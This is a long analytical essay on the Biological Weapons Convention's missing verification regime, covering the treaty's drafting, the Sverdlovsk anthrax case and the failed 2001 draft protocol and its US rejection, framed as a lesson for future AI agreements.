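# Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime, and what that suggests for verifying AI agreements

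## What the convention bans and what its authors left out

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty in which states promise never to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. Nearly every country belongs to it, and Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*). It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it has no inspectors. No international body is responsible for verification, which means collecting and assessing information to judge whether a state is keeping its treaty obligations. From 1995 to 2001 the members tried and failed to negotiate a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have filled this gap. Their failure is relevant to artificial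 intelligence because an agreement to limit or monitor AI would also need a way to check on a technology that people mostly use for peaceful ends.

### Five articles

An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, already banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, though many of its members reserved the right to use them against non-members and violators. The 1972 convention went further and banned possession. Its articles are short, and the later quarrels turned on five of them. (The full text, with an official history of the talks, is in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.)

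Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins unless both the type and the amount have a "justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Article III forbids members to transfer any of these items to anyone or to help anyone else get them.

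Article X, by contrast, gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and it requires them to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. It would normally protect the sale of a steel tank for growing bacteria to a foreign buyer, but if the buyer wants the tank for weapons, the seller may have broken Article III. Exporting and importing countries have long argued about who gets to decide which sales are peaceful.

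The other two articles deal with suspected violations. Under Article V, members agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems. Later conferences of the members built a formal consultation procedure on this commitment, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the United Nations Security Council, and every member must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", but the treaty gives the complaining state no means of gathering any. Five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a Council decision, so any of them can block an investigation of itself or an ally. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism, which the Council endorsed in 1988, for investigating the alleged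 use of chemical or biological weapons, but it does not cover factories suspected of making them.

### Why purpose decides

Under Article I, whether a biological agent is allowed depends on its purpose, type and quantity, not on whether it appears on a list. Arms-control specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. It doesn't go out of date, because it covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later recommended that negotiators give some examples of agents and toxins but advised against trying to list them all.

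The drawback of this rule is that finding a dangerous organism does not by itself prove a violation. For example, a company that makes a vaccine against a bacterial disease of cattle grows the bacterium in flasks of broth and then in a large steel tank called a fermenter. Its staff then kill the cells, purify what they need and bottle it. An army that wanted the live germ could use most of the same equipment and skills. The plant could become unlawful with no change to its equipment if its purpose changed. Most equipment, materials and knowledge in biology are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes.

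The word "quantities" in Article I sounds more promising, since quantities are something an inspector can measure. Nuclear inspectors do it all the time: they measure the uranium and plutonium in a plant, compare the total with the operator's books and ask where any missing kilograms went. Living things defeat this kind of accounting. A bacterium that divides every half hour doubles 48 times in a day, and 2 to the power of 48 is about 280 trillion, so with enough broth a single cell could in principle leave that many descendants by the next morning. A state with a vial in a freezer and an idle fermenter has no need of a stockpile. (Quantities aren't completely useless as evidence. A plant that turned out tonnes of a bacterium and sold no vaccine would have some explaining to do.)

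Article I also permits "protective" work. A government may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, mask or detector against it. Such biodefence, meaning research and preparation to protect people against biological attack, can look to outsiders much like the early stages of a weapons programme. Article I does not list research itself among the activities it forbids, which begin with "develop".

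### Why the treaty has no inspections

The British government, which first proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons, said at the outset that nobody could verify one. Its delegation submitted a working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 6 August 1968, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reprints. In it, the delegation conceded that verification in the usual sense "is not possible in either the chemical or the microbiological field". The organisms were needed in human and veterinary medicine, and an established or even a makeshift laboratory could produce them quickly and cheaply. The delegation believed that devising a fully effective system of control was "beyond the wit of man". Britain's representative told the conference that any system would be so intrusive that states would refuse it, and that even then it would not be fully effective.

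Britain still suggested some checking. It proposed in its paper that a body of experts under UN auspices might investigate accusations, that members should bind themselves to cooperate with that body, and that research which might arouse suspicion should be open to international investigation. But it presented the basic choice as one between new obligations without strict verification and "doing nothing at all".

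Sweden's delegate also admitted that perfect control was out of reach, but thought states could introduce checks in stages. They could begin with openness about their laboratories and factories, then submit periodic reports on stocks, staff and research, and then face questions about gaps in those reports. Finally, inspectors might visit sites, which the Swedes thought "would not be too difficult", particularly for biological weapons. They had in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency's controls on nuclear plants.

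The two governments largely agreed on the facts. They differed over whether checks that would miss some cheating were worth having, and the convention's members have argued about that ever since. There was also an unusual precedent for international control. In 1954 West Germany promised its future allies not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and accepted outside supervision of the promise. But West Germany was a defeated country asking to join an alliance, and neither superpower was in that position.

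The United States accepted a treaty without inspections partly for military reasons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare and confined the American programme to defensive research, saying that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States was therefore giving up these weapons whether or not other countries did, and a treaty would at least commit others to the same policy. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, made this point to Nixon in the spring of 1971, in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Neither the British nor the Soviet draft treaty provided for on-site verification, Kissinger wrote, and such verification "could not possibly be effective without also being extraordinarily intrusive", to the United States as well as to the Soviet Union.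 Since the weapons had "questionable utility", every agency in Washington considered a complaints procedure adequate.

That argument is coherent, but it depends on the claim about utility. A state can safely leave a ban unchecked if hardly anyone wants the weapon.

The Soviet Union had meanwhile been insisting that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons. Its representative warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. On 30 March 1971 Moscow gave way and introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The two superpowers then worked out a common version and submitted separate but identical texts on 5 August. Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological Weapons Breakdown* that they presented the result to other countries as a fait accompli, having dropped the formal verification provisions and left investigation to the Security Council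 alone, where each had a veto. If Kissinger's description of the drafts is right, the dropped provisions did not include on-site inspections, but they did include the British idea that someone other than the Council could investigate accusations.

Britain was unhappy with how its proposal had been changed. Newspaper headlines listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that Britain at first refused to sponsor the August draft and then, with Canada, proposed changes. By the end of September it had joined the sponsors. The General Assembly commended the treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it found the international controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the convention a "sham" in 1972 and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

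### How trust failed

In April 1979, four years after the treaty came into force, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city with a military microbiology centre, and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected that spores had leaked from the military site. When they raised the matter through the consultations that Article V provides for, Soviet officials repeated their explanation. The treaty gave the Americans no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council action on a complaint.

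The suspicion was correct. Senior defectors later described a large secret weapons programme, much of it in nominally civilian institutes. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had continued such a programme in breach of the convention and that Russia had inherited it. The Soviet Union had co-written the treaty's final text and was one of the three governments it names as its official keepers. The programme also weakened the reasoning of 1971, since the Soviet leadership evidently saw much more use in these weapons than Kissinger's agencies did. Whether inspectors would have found the programme is harder to say.

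The members' response in the 1980s was mild. At a review conference in September 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, and a meeting of experts worked out the procedures in the spring of 1987. The yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, cover such things as each government's high-containment laboratories (those built to handle the most dangerous microbes), its biodefence programme and any unusual outbreaks of disease. The members extended the measures at another conference in 1991.

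The returns have no legal force, and Tucker notes that only a minority of members sent them in regularly. Honest governments can use them to reassure their neighbours, but no one has the authority to check the forms, so a government with something to hide can leave it out. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start, and its returns did not mention its weapons programme.

### What the chemical treaty has

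The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, shows what the biological treaty lacks. It too defines the forbidden weapon by purpose, but it adds three schedules, or lists, of particular chemicals, graded by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Governments must declare the plants that make or handle listed chemicals above set amounts, such as 30 tonnes a year for the third schedule, which covers chemicals that industry produces in bulk. A permanent organisation in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, employs inspectors who routinely visit declared plants, even when no one has accused a member of a violation. A member that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. Much of this depends on the fact that chemicals do not multiply as organisms do, so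 no one can grow 30 tonnes of an industrial chemical from a vial.

Military value also helps explain why the chemical treaty has inspections and the biological one does not. In its 1968 paper, Britain predicted that states would refuse to give up chemical weapons without adequate verification, because armies had used them on a large scale and feared meeting them again. States held out for inspections in the chemical treaty but accepted a biological treaty without them because they thought they could do without germ weapons. The two treaties have also been held to different standards. In the early 1990s the administration of George H. W. Bush maintained that the biological convention could not be verified, partly because no negotiated inspections would be intrusive enough to detect a hidden programme. Yet it supported the chemical treaty, whose inspections, as Tucker points out, cannot give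 absolute confidence either.

When negotiators tried to design a verification system for the biological convention, they borrowed much of the chemical treaty's system and changed some of the names. A declaration is a state's formal list of its relevant facilities and activities. Visits involve no accusation. A transparency visit goes to a randomly chosen declared facility to check its declaration, and a clarification visit settles a specific question about a declaration or an apparently missing one. An investigation is an inspection prompted by an accusation that a state has broken the treaty. During any visit or investigation, the hosts could use managed access, rules that let them cover equipment, withhold papers or route inspectors around a sensitive room, as long as they still found some way to answer the inspectors' question.

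## How the draft protocol would have worked and how the talks ended

At their third review conference, held in Geneva in September 1991, the convention's members could not agree on whether to add inspections. Some governments wanted legally binding checks, while the administration of George H. W. Bush held that no one could verify the treaty. Tucker writes that the United States reluctantly accepted a study instead of a negotiation, under strong pressure from its European allies. The conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Governments that opposed inspections could join without conceding anything because the experts had no power to negotiate.

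VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Twelve, such as satellite photography, did not require inspectors to enter a site. The other nine would send inspectors in to interview staff, look for key equipment, audit records, take samples, examine people medically or stay permanently. The experts concluded that some of the measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the convention, as James Revill of the UN's disarmament research institute recalls in the volume edited by Lele. Tucker points out that they wrote "would" when they could have written "might". The finding was still modest, because a measure can contribute something and still miss a well-hidden programme.

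### From the mandate to the composite text

Bill Clinton's administration, which took office in January 1993, viewed verification more favorably than its predecessor had. In September 1994, a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group, a body open to every member, to negotiate a "legally binding instrument". D. B. Venkatesh Varma, who took part for India from 1997 to 2000, writes in Lele's volume that the group's mandate covered not only verification but also definitions, the confidence-building measures and peaceful cooperation under Article X. Varma attributes this breadth to the optimism of the time, when diplomats hoped that a wider protocol would attract more members. Because the group worked by consensus, this breadth also let a government that cared mainly about trade hold up the inspections until it was satisfied on trade, and vice versa.

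The mandate for the talks mentioned "possible verification measures". Donald Mahley, the American diplomat who later led his country's delegation, told the 1994 conference that declarations and visits would provide a "solid foundation for the verification regime". *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) quotes that speech, along with an American proposal for short-notice measures that would reach commercial, academic and government sites. Yet by Tucker's account, Washington insisted on banning the word "verification" from the negotiations. The protocol was to help members spot discrepancies, pursue particular concerns and settle them by direct diplomacy, which is a more modest aim than judging whether a state is keeping its obligations.

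Delegates still sometimes used the word "verification". In negotiating papers from March 1997, the BWC Ad Hoc Group wrote of a "[verification] protocol", with the word in the square brackets diplomats use to mark wording that someone has not accepted. In April 1999, the leaders of the NATO countries, including the United States, called for a protocol with "effective verification measures".

The Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995 and spent two years on preliminary discussion. In July 1997 it moved to a "rolling text", a draft that delegates revised at each session, with brackets around whatever remained in dispute. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) attached this text to its October report with a note that the draft was "without prejudice to the positions of delegations". Governments could therefore help word an article they had no intention of accepting. Varma remembers 30 to 40 delegations drafting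 actively and 80 to 100 states in the room. Over the years, members submitted more than 450 working papers, including 78 from South Africa, 44 from Britain, 27 from Russia and 16 from the United States.

Many of these people had the new chemical treaty in mind. According to Varma, India regarded it as the "gold standard" and wanted to follow it as closely as possible. Looking back in 2010, Mahley called the treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations, because so many committed Western delegations had taken it as their model (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

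By early 2001 the rolling text still contained more than 1,000 brackets. Brugger reports in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* that the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had been consulting delegations privately since July 2000. In February South Africa and the European Union, among others, asked him for a complete draft. On 30 March 2001 he issued the composite text, which kept most of the wording that delegates had already agreed and used his own compromises for the rest. The United Nations' *Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development* (2001), document BWC/AD HOC GROUP/CRP.8, runs to 210 pages with its annexes. Varma thinks that Tóth meant well and "precipitated a crisis". The complete draft made governments decide whether they could accept the whole protocol, which they had not had to do while the brackets remained.

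### What a vaccine plant would have declared

Two detailed guides show what the protocol would have meant for a hypothetical company making anthrax vaccine for cattle in a country that had joined. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* summarises the draft neutrally. Pearson, Dando and Sims, who favoured the draft, review it article by article in *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001).

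Within 180 days of the protocol taking effect for it, the plant's government would have had to declare any offensive weapons programme it had run between 1 January 1946 and the day the convention bound it, and any defensive programme of the previous ten years. After that, it would have had to declare its current activities and facilities by 30 April each year.

The draft set out triggers that determined which sites belonged in the yearly declaration. Laboratories with the highest level of biological containment always had to be declared. Those one level down had to be declared only if they had more than 100 square metres of working space and had made vaccines, carried out certain other kinds of production or genetically modified an agent on the draft's list. Laboratories that contained plant diseases had a similar size threshold. Work with a listed agent could also trigger a declaration if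 it involved certain production equipment, certain kinds of genetic engineering or turning the agent into an aerosol, a mist fine enough to breathe in. Biodefence programmes had a separate declaration, with exemptions for smaller sites. The last group of triggers covered production, and would have included the cattle-vaccine plant if it met the draft's conditions for vaccine makers.

The list of agents only helped governments decide what to declare. It did not replace the general-purpose criterion, and the draft stated that unlisted organisms could matter just as much. Bargaining partly determined what was on the list. Tóth kept *Brucella suis*, a bacterium that infects pigs and people, and left out its close relative *Brucella abortus*, which infects cattle and people.

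Pearson and colleagues expected the draft protocol to cover only tens of facilities in a typical developed country, far fewer than governments have to declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A government that failed to send its yearly declaration would have lost access to everyone else's once its own was six months overdue. If the delay continued, it could also have lost its seat on the organisation's governing council and its vote in the yearly conference. If it sent a declaration but left out the vaccine plant, the organisation's director-general could have asked it to declare the plant.

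### How the plant would have received visitors

Under the draft, the new organisation could make at most 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 would be transparency visits to randomly selected facilities, and 6 to 30 would be to governments that had asked for help, for instance with filling in their forms. Any clarification visits would also count toward the limit.

A country's chance of a transparency visit rose with the number of facilities it declared, but no country would receive more than seven visits in a year. Every country that declared facilities would receive at least two in five years, and no single facility would receive more than three in that time. Factories that used microbes to make commercial products such as antibiotics were exempt until the members reviewed the protocol, which they would do within five years, but the vaccine plant was not exempt.

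To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that members declared 1,000 facilities open to these visits and the organisation made 75 visits a year. A country with 40 such facilities would expect three visits a year, and the vaccine plant would have a 7.5 per cent chance of being drawn in any one year, or roughly one in three over five years. A country with 200 facilities would expect 15 visits, but the ceiling of seven would cut the chance for each of its plants by more than half.

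If the vaccine plant were chosen by lot, its government would get 14 days' notice. A team of no more than four people could normally bring instant cameras, voice recorders, protective equipment and computers, but only the hosts could operate the cameras. The hosts would also decide how much of the plant the visitors saw and which records they read, and would receive copies of everything the team took away. If the government wished, the team could stay for up to two more days to give technical advice.

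A clarification visit would have begun with a question about a declaration. If the plant's declaration mentioned two large fermenters but a neighbouring government saw four in a company brochure, the neighbour could write to the plant's government, which had 20 days to reply under the draft's consultation procedure, or put the question through the director-general. The director-general could also query the declaration on the organisation's own behalf. If letters did not resolve the matter, the parties would meet. If that failed too, the director-general could suggest that the government invite a team to the plant.

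The government could decline, but if it had offered no visit after 21 days, the question would go to the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, which could vote to impose one. The plant would then have seven days' notice, and its hosts would have the same protections as in a transparency visit. A determined government could therefore spend weeks on correspondence and meetings, lose the vote and still control what the visitors saw. However, it could not end the matter by ignoring it, as any government could with the old yearly returns.

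### How an accusation would have led to an investigation

Now suppose people in the town downwind of the plant begin to die of anthrax. The government blames bad meat. Another member suspects that the plant has been growing anthrax for weapons and has let some escape, much as American officials suspected about Sverdlovsk in 1979.

That member could ask for a field investigation, which would study the area and the outbreak, or for a facility investigation of the plant itself. It had to send the director-general details such as the approximate time and place of the suspected violation, and it could not rely on mass media reports alone as evidence. The Executive Council then voted on the request. The draft set a different voting rule for each kind of case, counting only members who were present and voted.

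| What the request concerns | Rule in the Executive Council | Votes needed if all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
| A suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
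| A suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a majority approves | 26 to approve |
| A suspicious facility | Goes ahead only if a majority approves | 26 to approve |

Under the draft, a state that believed it was under attack could get investigators onto its own territory almost automatically. Sending them to an outbreak or a building in another country was harder, and the state accusing the vaccine plant would have needed a majority whichever investigation it chose. Still, the draft was a large change from the Security Council veto, because the Soviet Union would have needed at least half of the votes cast to stop an investigation of Sverdlovsk.

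If the Council approved a facility investigation, the host government would receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team landed. It had to let the team into the plant within 108 hours (four and a half days) of that notice. Up to 25 investigators could then work for up to 84 consecutive hours, starting with the least intrusive methods and using more intrusive ones only as their task required. A field investigation could involve up to 30 people and last up to 30 days. If it found evidence pointing to the plant, investigators could enter only after a new request and another vote.

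Inside the plant, the rules of managed access let the hosts limit the time in any room, close off particularly sensitive areas that had nothing to do with the accusation, and refuse to allow sampling. The host government had the final word on access, but it had to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. For example, a company that refused a sample from a fermenter might offer its batch records.

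The team's report would go to the Executive Council. If the members found a violation, their yearly conference could suspend some of the offender's rights or recommend collective measures against it. They could also take the case to the Security Council or the General Assembly. The Executive Council could act against an accuser that abused the procedure, for instance by taking away its right to ask for more investigations.

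Tucker considers these investigation procedures surprisingly strong, and the provisions for routine visits and for declaring biodefence work weak. The details support him, at least for the visits. A transparency visit would have been a cooperative tour on two weeks' notice, while an investigation could have brought 25 specialists to a factory within days against its government's wishes. But a government would have had to make a public accusation to start an investigation, and Pearson and colleagues themselves expected such cases to be extremely rare, so in an ordinary year the system would have consisted of forms and a few dozen visits.

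### The organisation behind it

An Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with a staff of about 250 in The Hague or Geneva, would have run all this. As in the chemical organisation, every member would have sat in a conference that normally met once a year. Between conferences, an Executive Council would have handled requests and complaints. Its members would have served for two years, with 12 seats for Western and similar states, 11 for Africa, 9 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 each for Eastern Europe and for East Asia and the Pacific, and 5 for West and South Asia. A secretariat under the director-general would have collected the declarations and sent out the teams. A Cooperation Committee of 57 states would have dealt with trade and assistance, since the draft contained promises about technology as well as rules on exports.

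Sixty-five states had to ratify the protocol before it could take effect, including a minimum number from each region. Pearson and colleagues praised this formula because no single country could keep the protocol from taking effect by staying out. But the protocol would not have been worth having without the biggest biotechnology powers, and within four months that had become the main problem.

### The last session

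Delegates first discussed the composite text in April and May 2001. Their reactions were mixed, but the session ended "with applause and some sense of accomplishment", according to Jenni Rissanen, who followed the talks in Geneva for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group (*Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, 2001). When the final session opened on 23 July, the group had four weeks left to finish before the convention's next review conference in November.

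Tóth's draft now had wide support. Brazil, speaking for 35 countries from several regions, called the text a basis for finishing the work quickly. The European Union, Japan and South Africa took the same position. Even Iran and Cuba, which had been reluctant, said they were ready to work on it. By the morning of 25 July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states that took an active part had accepted the text as the basis for an agreement. According to Rissanen's *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001), some delegates suspected others of hurrying to praise the text to "score cheap points", because everyone expected the Americans to reject it.

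The praise also came with conditions. Jez Littlewood, whose account of the talks Tucker reviews, counts 28 states that asked for 87 specific changes to the composite text and threatened to block consensus unless they were satisfied. Some of the changes contradicted one another. No delegation endorsed the whole draft, but none had rejected it yet.

On 25 July Mahley did so for the United States. The new administration of George W. Bush would not support the text "even with changes", and it also rejected the draft's whole approach. Mahley said the protocol would do little to deter countries that sought biological weapons, while the visits would put American commercial and security secrets at risk. The administration promised other ideas in the coming months but did not say what they were. Tucker writes that many delegates found it especially galling that the United States, after years of keeping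 the word "verification" out of the talks, now objected that the draft could not verify compliance.

Most governments replied mildly. Canada expressed regret, Japan expressed disappointment, and the European Union said it did not share the American conclusion. Cuba complained that one country's "hegemonic" interests were holding the world hostage. Governments had agreed that month on rules for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change without the United States, but delegates in Geneva decided not to "do a Kyoto" and continue without it. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and some diplomats also thought that China, Russia and others would stay out if the Americans did, leaving only the protocol's strongest supporters to inspect one another. On 3 August Tóth reported that an overwhelming majority still supported the composite text as a basis for an agreement, but that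 delegates saw no way to finish it without American participation.

The group then had only a report left to write, but failed to complete it in two weeks. Delegates first argued over whether to say that they had "not been able" to fulfil their mandate or, as the European Union preferred, had "not yet" been able to. The United States wanted no mention of the mandate at all. On 16 August, delegates agreed on a paragraph stating that the mandate "remains in force and determines future work" of the group.

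Then they came to the description of the session itself. Cuba and Iran wanted the report to name the United States as the country that had stopped the talks, and the United States refused. Brazil, Chile and Mexico suggested the words "one delegation" instead. The Western states would accept only Tóth's neutral paragraph or none. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, offered to leave his paragraph unchanged if everyone's statements went into an annex, but the Western states refused that too. As a last resort, Tóth proposed a report containing only the paragraph on the mandate, which everybody had already accepted. Several non-aligned countries rejected it as too little. In the early hours of Saturday 18 August he closed the session without a report, which left the members without even a formal statement that their negotiations could continue.

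### How near agreement was

Pearson and colleagues, who wanted the United States to reconsider, wrote that a protocol was "within reach" after ten years of work. Their best evidence is the list of governments that voiced support in the last week of July. But those governments had endorsed a basis for finishing the negotiations, which committed them to very little. Tóth himself told the final session that six subjects needed more work, and they covered nearly every part of the system: definitions, declarations, the visits and queries that followed them, transfers of goods and materials, investigations, and the conditions for the protocol to take effect.

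Littlewood worked for the secretariat of the talks and sat in on all the official sessions from July 1998 to the end. He calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure, but also writes that the draft "was not a done deal waiting for U.S. approval". Tucker reports Littlewood's judgment that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia professed support for the protocol while using every opportunity to slow the talks and weaken the text, and that they condemned the American decision in public but secretly welcomed it. Littlewood also does not treat the draft as ready to be revived. In *The Ad Hoc Group in hindsight*, a talk to the convention's members, Littlewood (2023) called the experience a point of reference and "not a starting point".

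Varma confirms much of this from the Indian side. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that other countries would not accept, and it opposed investigations of unusual outbreaks. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted common rules to govern national export controls. The Western group was also split. Leading European delegations wanted visits to check the declarations closely, while the United States would accept visits only to promote openness. Varma thinks the American refusal drew most of the public blame, though other national positions were also major obstacles. But Varma left the negotiations in 2000 and does not say that any government was glad they collapsed. The two accounts conflict on India. Littlewood puts it among the states that dragged their feet, while Varma insists that it bargained as hard as it could "short of blocking consensus".

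It is hard to check whether governments were secretly relieved, and a former Indian negotiator is not a neutral witness to India's conduct. But some evidence from the time supports Littlewood. Rissanen, writing that summer, thought that some countries wanted the report to blame the United States partly to draw attention away from their own reluctance. Australia's ambassador told the group on 26 July that some members had "never really projected a sense of urgency about the Protocol". It seems likely that several governments were relieved, but this evidence does not establish which ones.

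Tucker thinks countries such as India, Russia and Iran could not have blocked the protocol if the United States had backed it. Formally, any one of them could have, since the group decided by consensus. Tucker can be right only if none of them would have dared to oppose the United States, Europe and most of the developing world alone and take the blame. That is plausible for India, which cared about its standing in these talks, but less so for Russia or Iran. With 87 requested changes and under four weeks to go, an agreement by 17 August was unlikely even with American support. An agreement a year or two later was a real possibility, but the American decision ended the attempt to reach one.

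## The American case against the draft and the case for it

Most of Mahley's ten-page statement of 25 July 2001 explained why the United States thought that rewriting could not fix the protocol. The State Department published the text in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). A senior official said that an American review had found 37 problems with the draft, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The administration did not publish the list, so Mahley's statement is the best guide to its reasons.

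### Too many sites and too few visits

Mahley wanted a protocol to help uncover forbidden work and to deter a "rogue state" from running a weapons programme, or at least hinder it. For either purpose, inspectors would need to know where such work might happen. Mahley said the United States had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of sites that could be relevant to the convention, and that their number and locations kept changing. He had no hope of compiling a complete register, let alone keeping it complete.

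He argued that the chemical treaty's inspectors have an easier job. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, but only a limited number of plants can make them economically. Because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, those plants need equipment that an expert can recognise. The treaty's members could therefore agree to declare all such plants and allow regular inspections. Finding an undeclared plant of this kind would itself be a reason to question its government. Biology has no equivalent, because a government could use almost any sizeable biological facility for weapons work, and an undeclared fermenter usually has an innocent purpose.

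Mahley called the result "twice-removed randomness". Governments would declare an almost random selection of the sites that a weapons-maker might use, and visitors would see a random selection of those. If a country had, hypothetically, 10,000 relevant sites and declared 50 of them, the draft's maximum of seven transparency visits a year would cover at most seven of the 10,000.

Mahley also expected the "overwhelming bulk" of the visits to take place in the states least likely to be making weapons, even with the ceiling of seven, because the draw favoured countries with many declared facilities.

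Mahley said that his government had considered the most intrusive and extensive inspections physically possible and had concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. It also doubted that most other countries would accept them. Much of his argument depends on this conclusion, because it extends his complaint that the draft was weak into a case against any draft of the same type. Yet he offered the least evidence for it, mentioning "extensive analysis" but describing none of it.

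If the visits would bring no benefit, even modest harm is too much. Mahley thought they would put trade secrets and defence information at risk. He also feared they would throw suspicion on innocent firms, since a company that covered its equipment to protect a process might seem to be hiding something worse. He told reporters the same day that the United States could not base a judgment about compliance on the information the protocol produced, however much there was (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

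He allowed that investigations of suspicious sites, including undeclared ones, might have "some value" if they went to the right places, but he did not think they could work as part of this protocol. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, had heard rumours that Washington would prefer a protocol built mainly on such investigations, and in *Allergic Reaction* she predicted that it would not work. No government had asked for a challenge inspection in the first four years of the chemical treaty, so a permanent team of biological inspectors would spend years idle and lose its skills. Inspectors borrowed for the occasion might come from foreign competitors of the company under inspection.

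### False confidence

Some American officials went further and argued that a weak check could be worse than none. William Farish, the ambassador in London, wrote to a British newspaper on 28 July that under the protocol people "would labour under a false sense of security" and "our defences would be exposed" (quoted in Pearson and colleagues).

The argument was an old one in arms control debates. It holds that a cheat can be safer under a treaty whose checks miss the violation than under one that everyone knows is unchecked. A government could hide a weapons programme at an undeclared site, submit accurate forms about everything else, and welcome visitors, who would find nothing wrong. Other governments would then relax, spend less on vaccines and intelligence, and discount the warnings they did get.

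This could happen only if somebody were fooled. The American government was unlikely to be, since Mahley said that same week that the protocol would not raise its confidence at all. Pearson and colleagues expected that no member would change its intelligence priorities, and that governments would use the declarations to decide where to look harder. Small states with little intelligence-gathering capacity of their own would be more at risk of being fooled, and a parliament looking for a reason to cut a defence budget might be too.

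The size of the danger depends on what the inspectors would claim. A report that a declaration matches what four visitors saw in two days should mislead fewer people than a certificate that a country has no biological weapons. The draft provided only for the first kind of report. According to Rosenberg, this was partly because the Americans had the stated purpose of the random visits changed from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations".

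Having no information can also mislead, because a government that can only guess what its neighbour's laboratories are doing may well overestimate the threat. Pearson and colleagues point to historical research on germ-weapons programmes up to 1945, which found that misperceptions could lead a state to start an offensive programme.

### The draft compared with the bare convention

On the day of Mahley's speech, the State Department's deputy spokesman said that the protocol added "nothing new to our verification capabilities" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Sees "Significant Risks" in Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Pearson and colleagues replied that this was untrue, because the convention on its own had no such capabilities. They accused the United States of repeatedly failing to compare the protocol with the existing convention. A shortened version of their comparison follows.

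| Task | Convention alone | Convention with the draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what facilities a state has | Yearly returns without legal force, often missing or patchy | Compulsory declarations, with penalties for not sending them |
| Checking a declaration | Nothing | Analysis by the organisation's staff, and random visits |
| Settling a question about a declaration | No set procedure | Letters, then a meeting, then a clarification visit |
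| Looking into alleged use of biological weapons | Possible investigation by the UN Secretary-General, if the state concerned invites one | Field investigation |
| Looking into a suspicious facility | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Facility investigation |
| Making the ban a matter of criminal law | No explicit requirement | Every member must pass criminal laws |

More procedures do not automatically produce more knowledge, and Mahley did compare having the protocol with having none. He said in his news conference that "not having this Protocol is better than having one". But to conclude that, he had to treat almost everything in the right-hand column as worthless to American security, and experience with the chemical treaty suggests otherwise. Pearson and colleagues quote John Gee, the deputy head of the chemical weapons organisation, who said in 1999 that governments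 had previously had only press reports, intelligence estimates "and so forth" to go on. Gee thought the declarations had answered many of their questions. Most of those questions were about honest states, but answering them lets a government pay more attention to the others.

### What the draft was supposed to achieve

In Rosenberg's view, American officials were attacking the protocol for failing at something it was never meant to do. Its purpose was to raise or remove suspicions so that governments would know where to direct their own intelligence services, not to find a "smoking gun". Nobody had promised that it would meet the American standard, under which a treaty is verifiable only if a violation can be detected with high confidence before it becomes a military threat to the United States.

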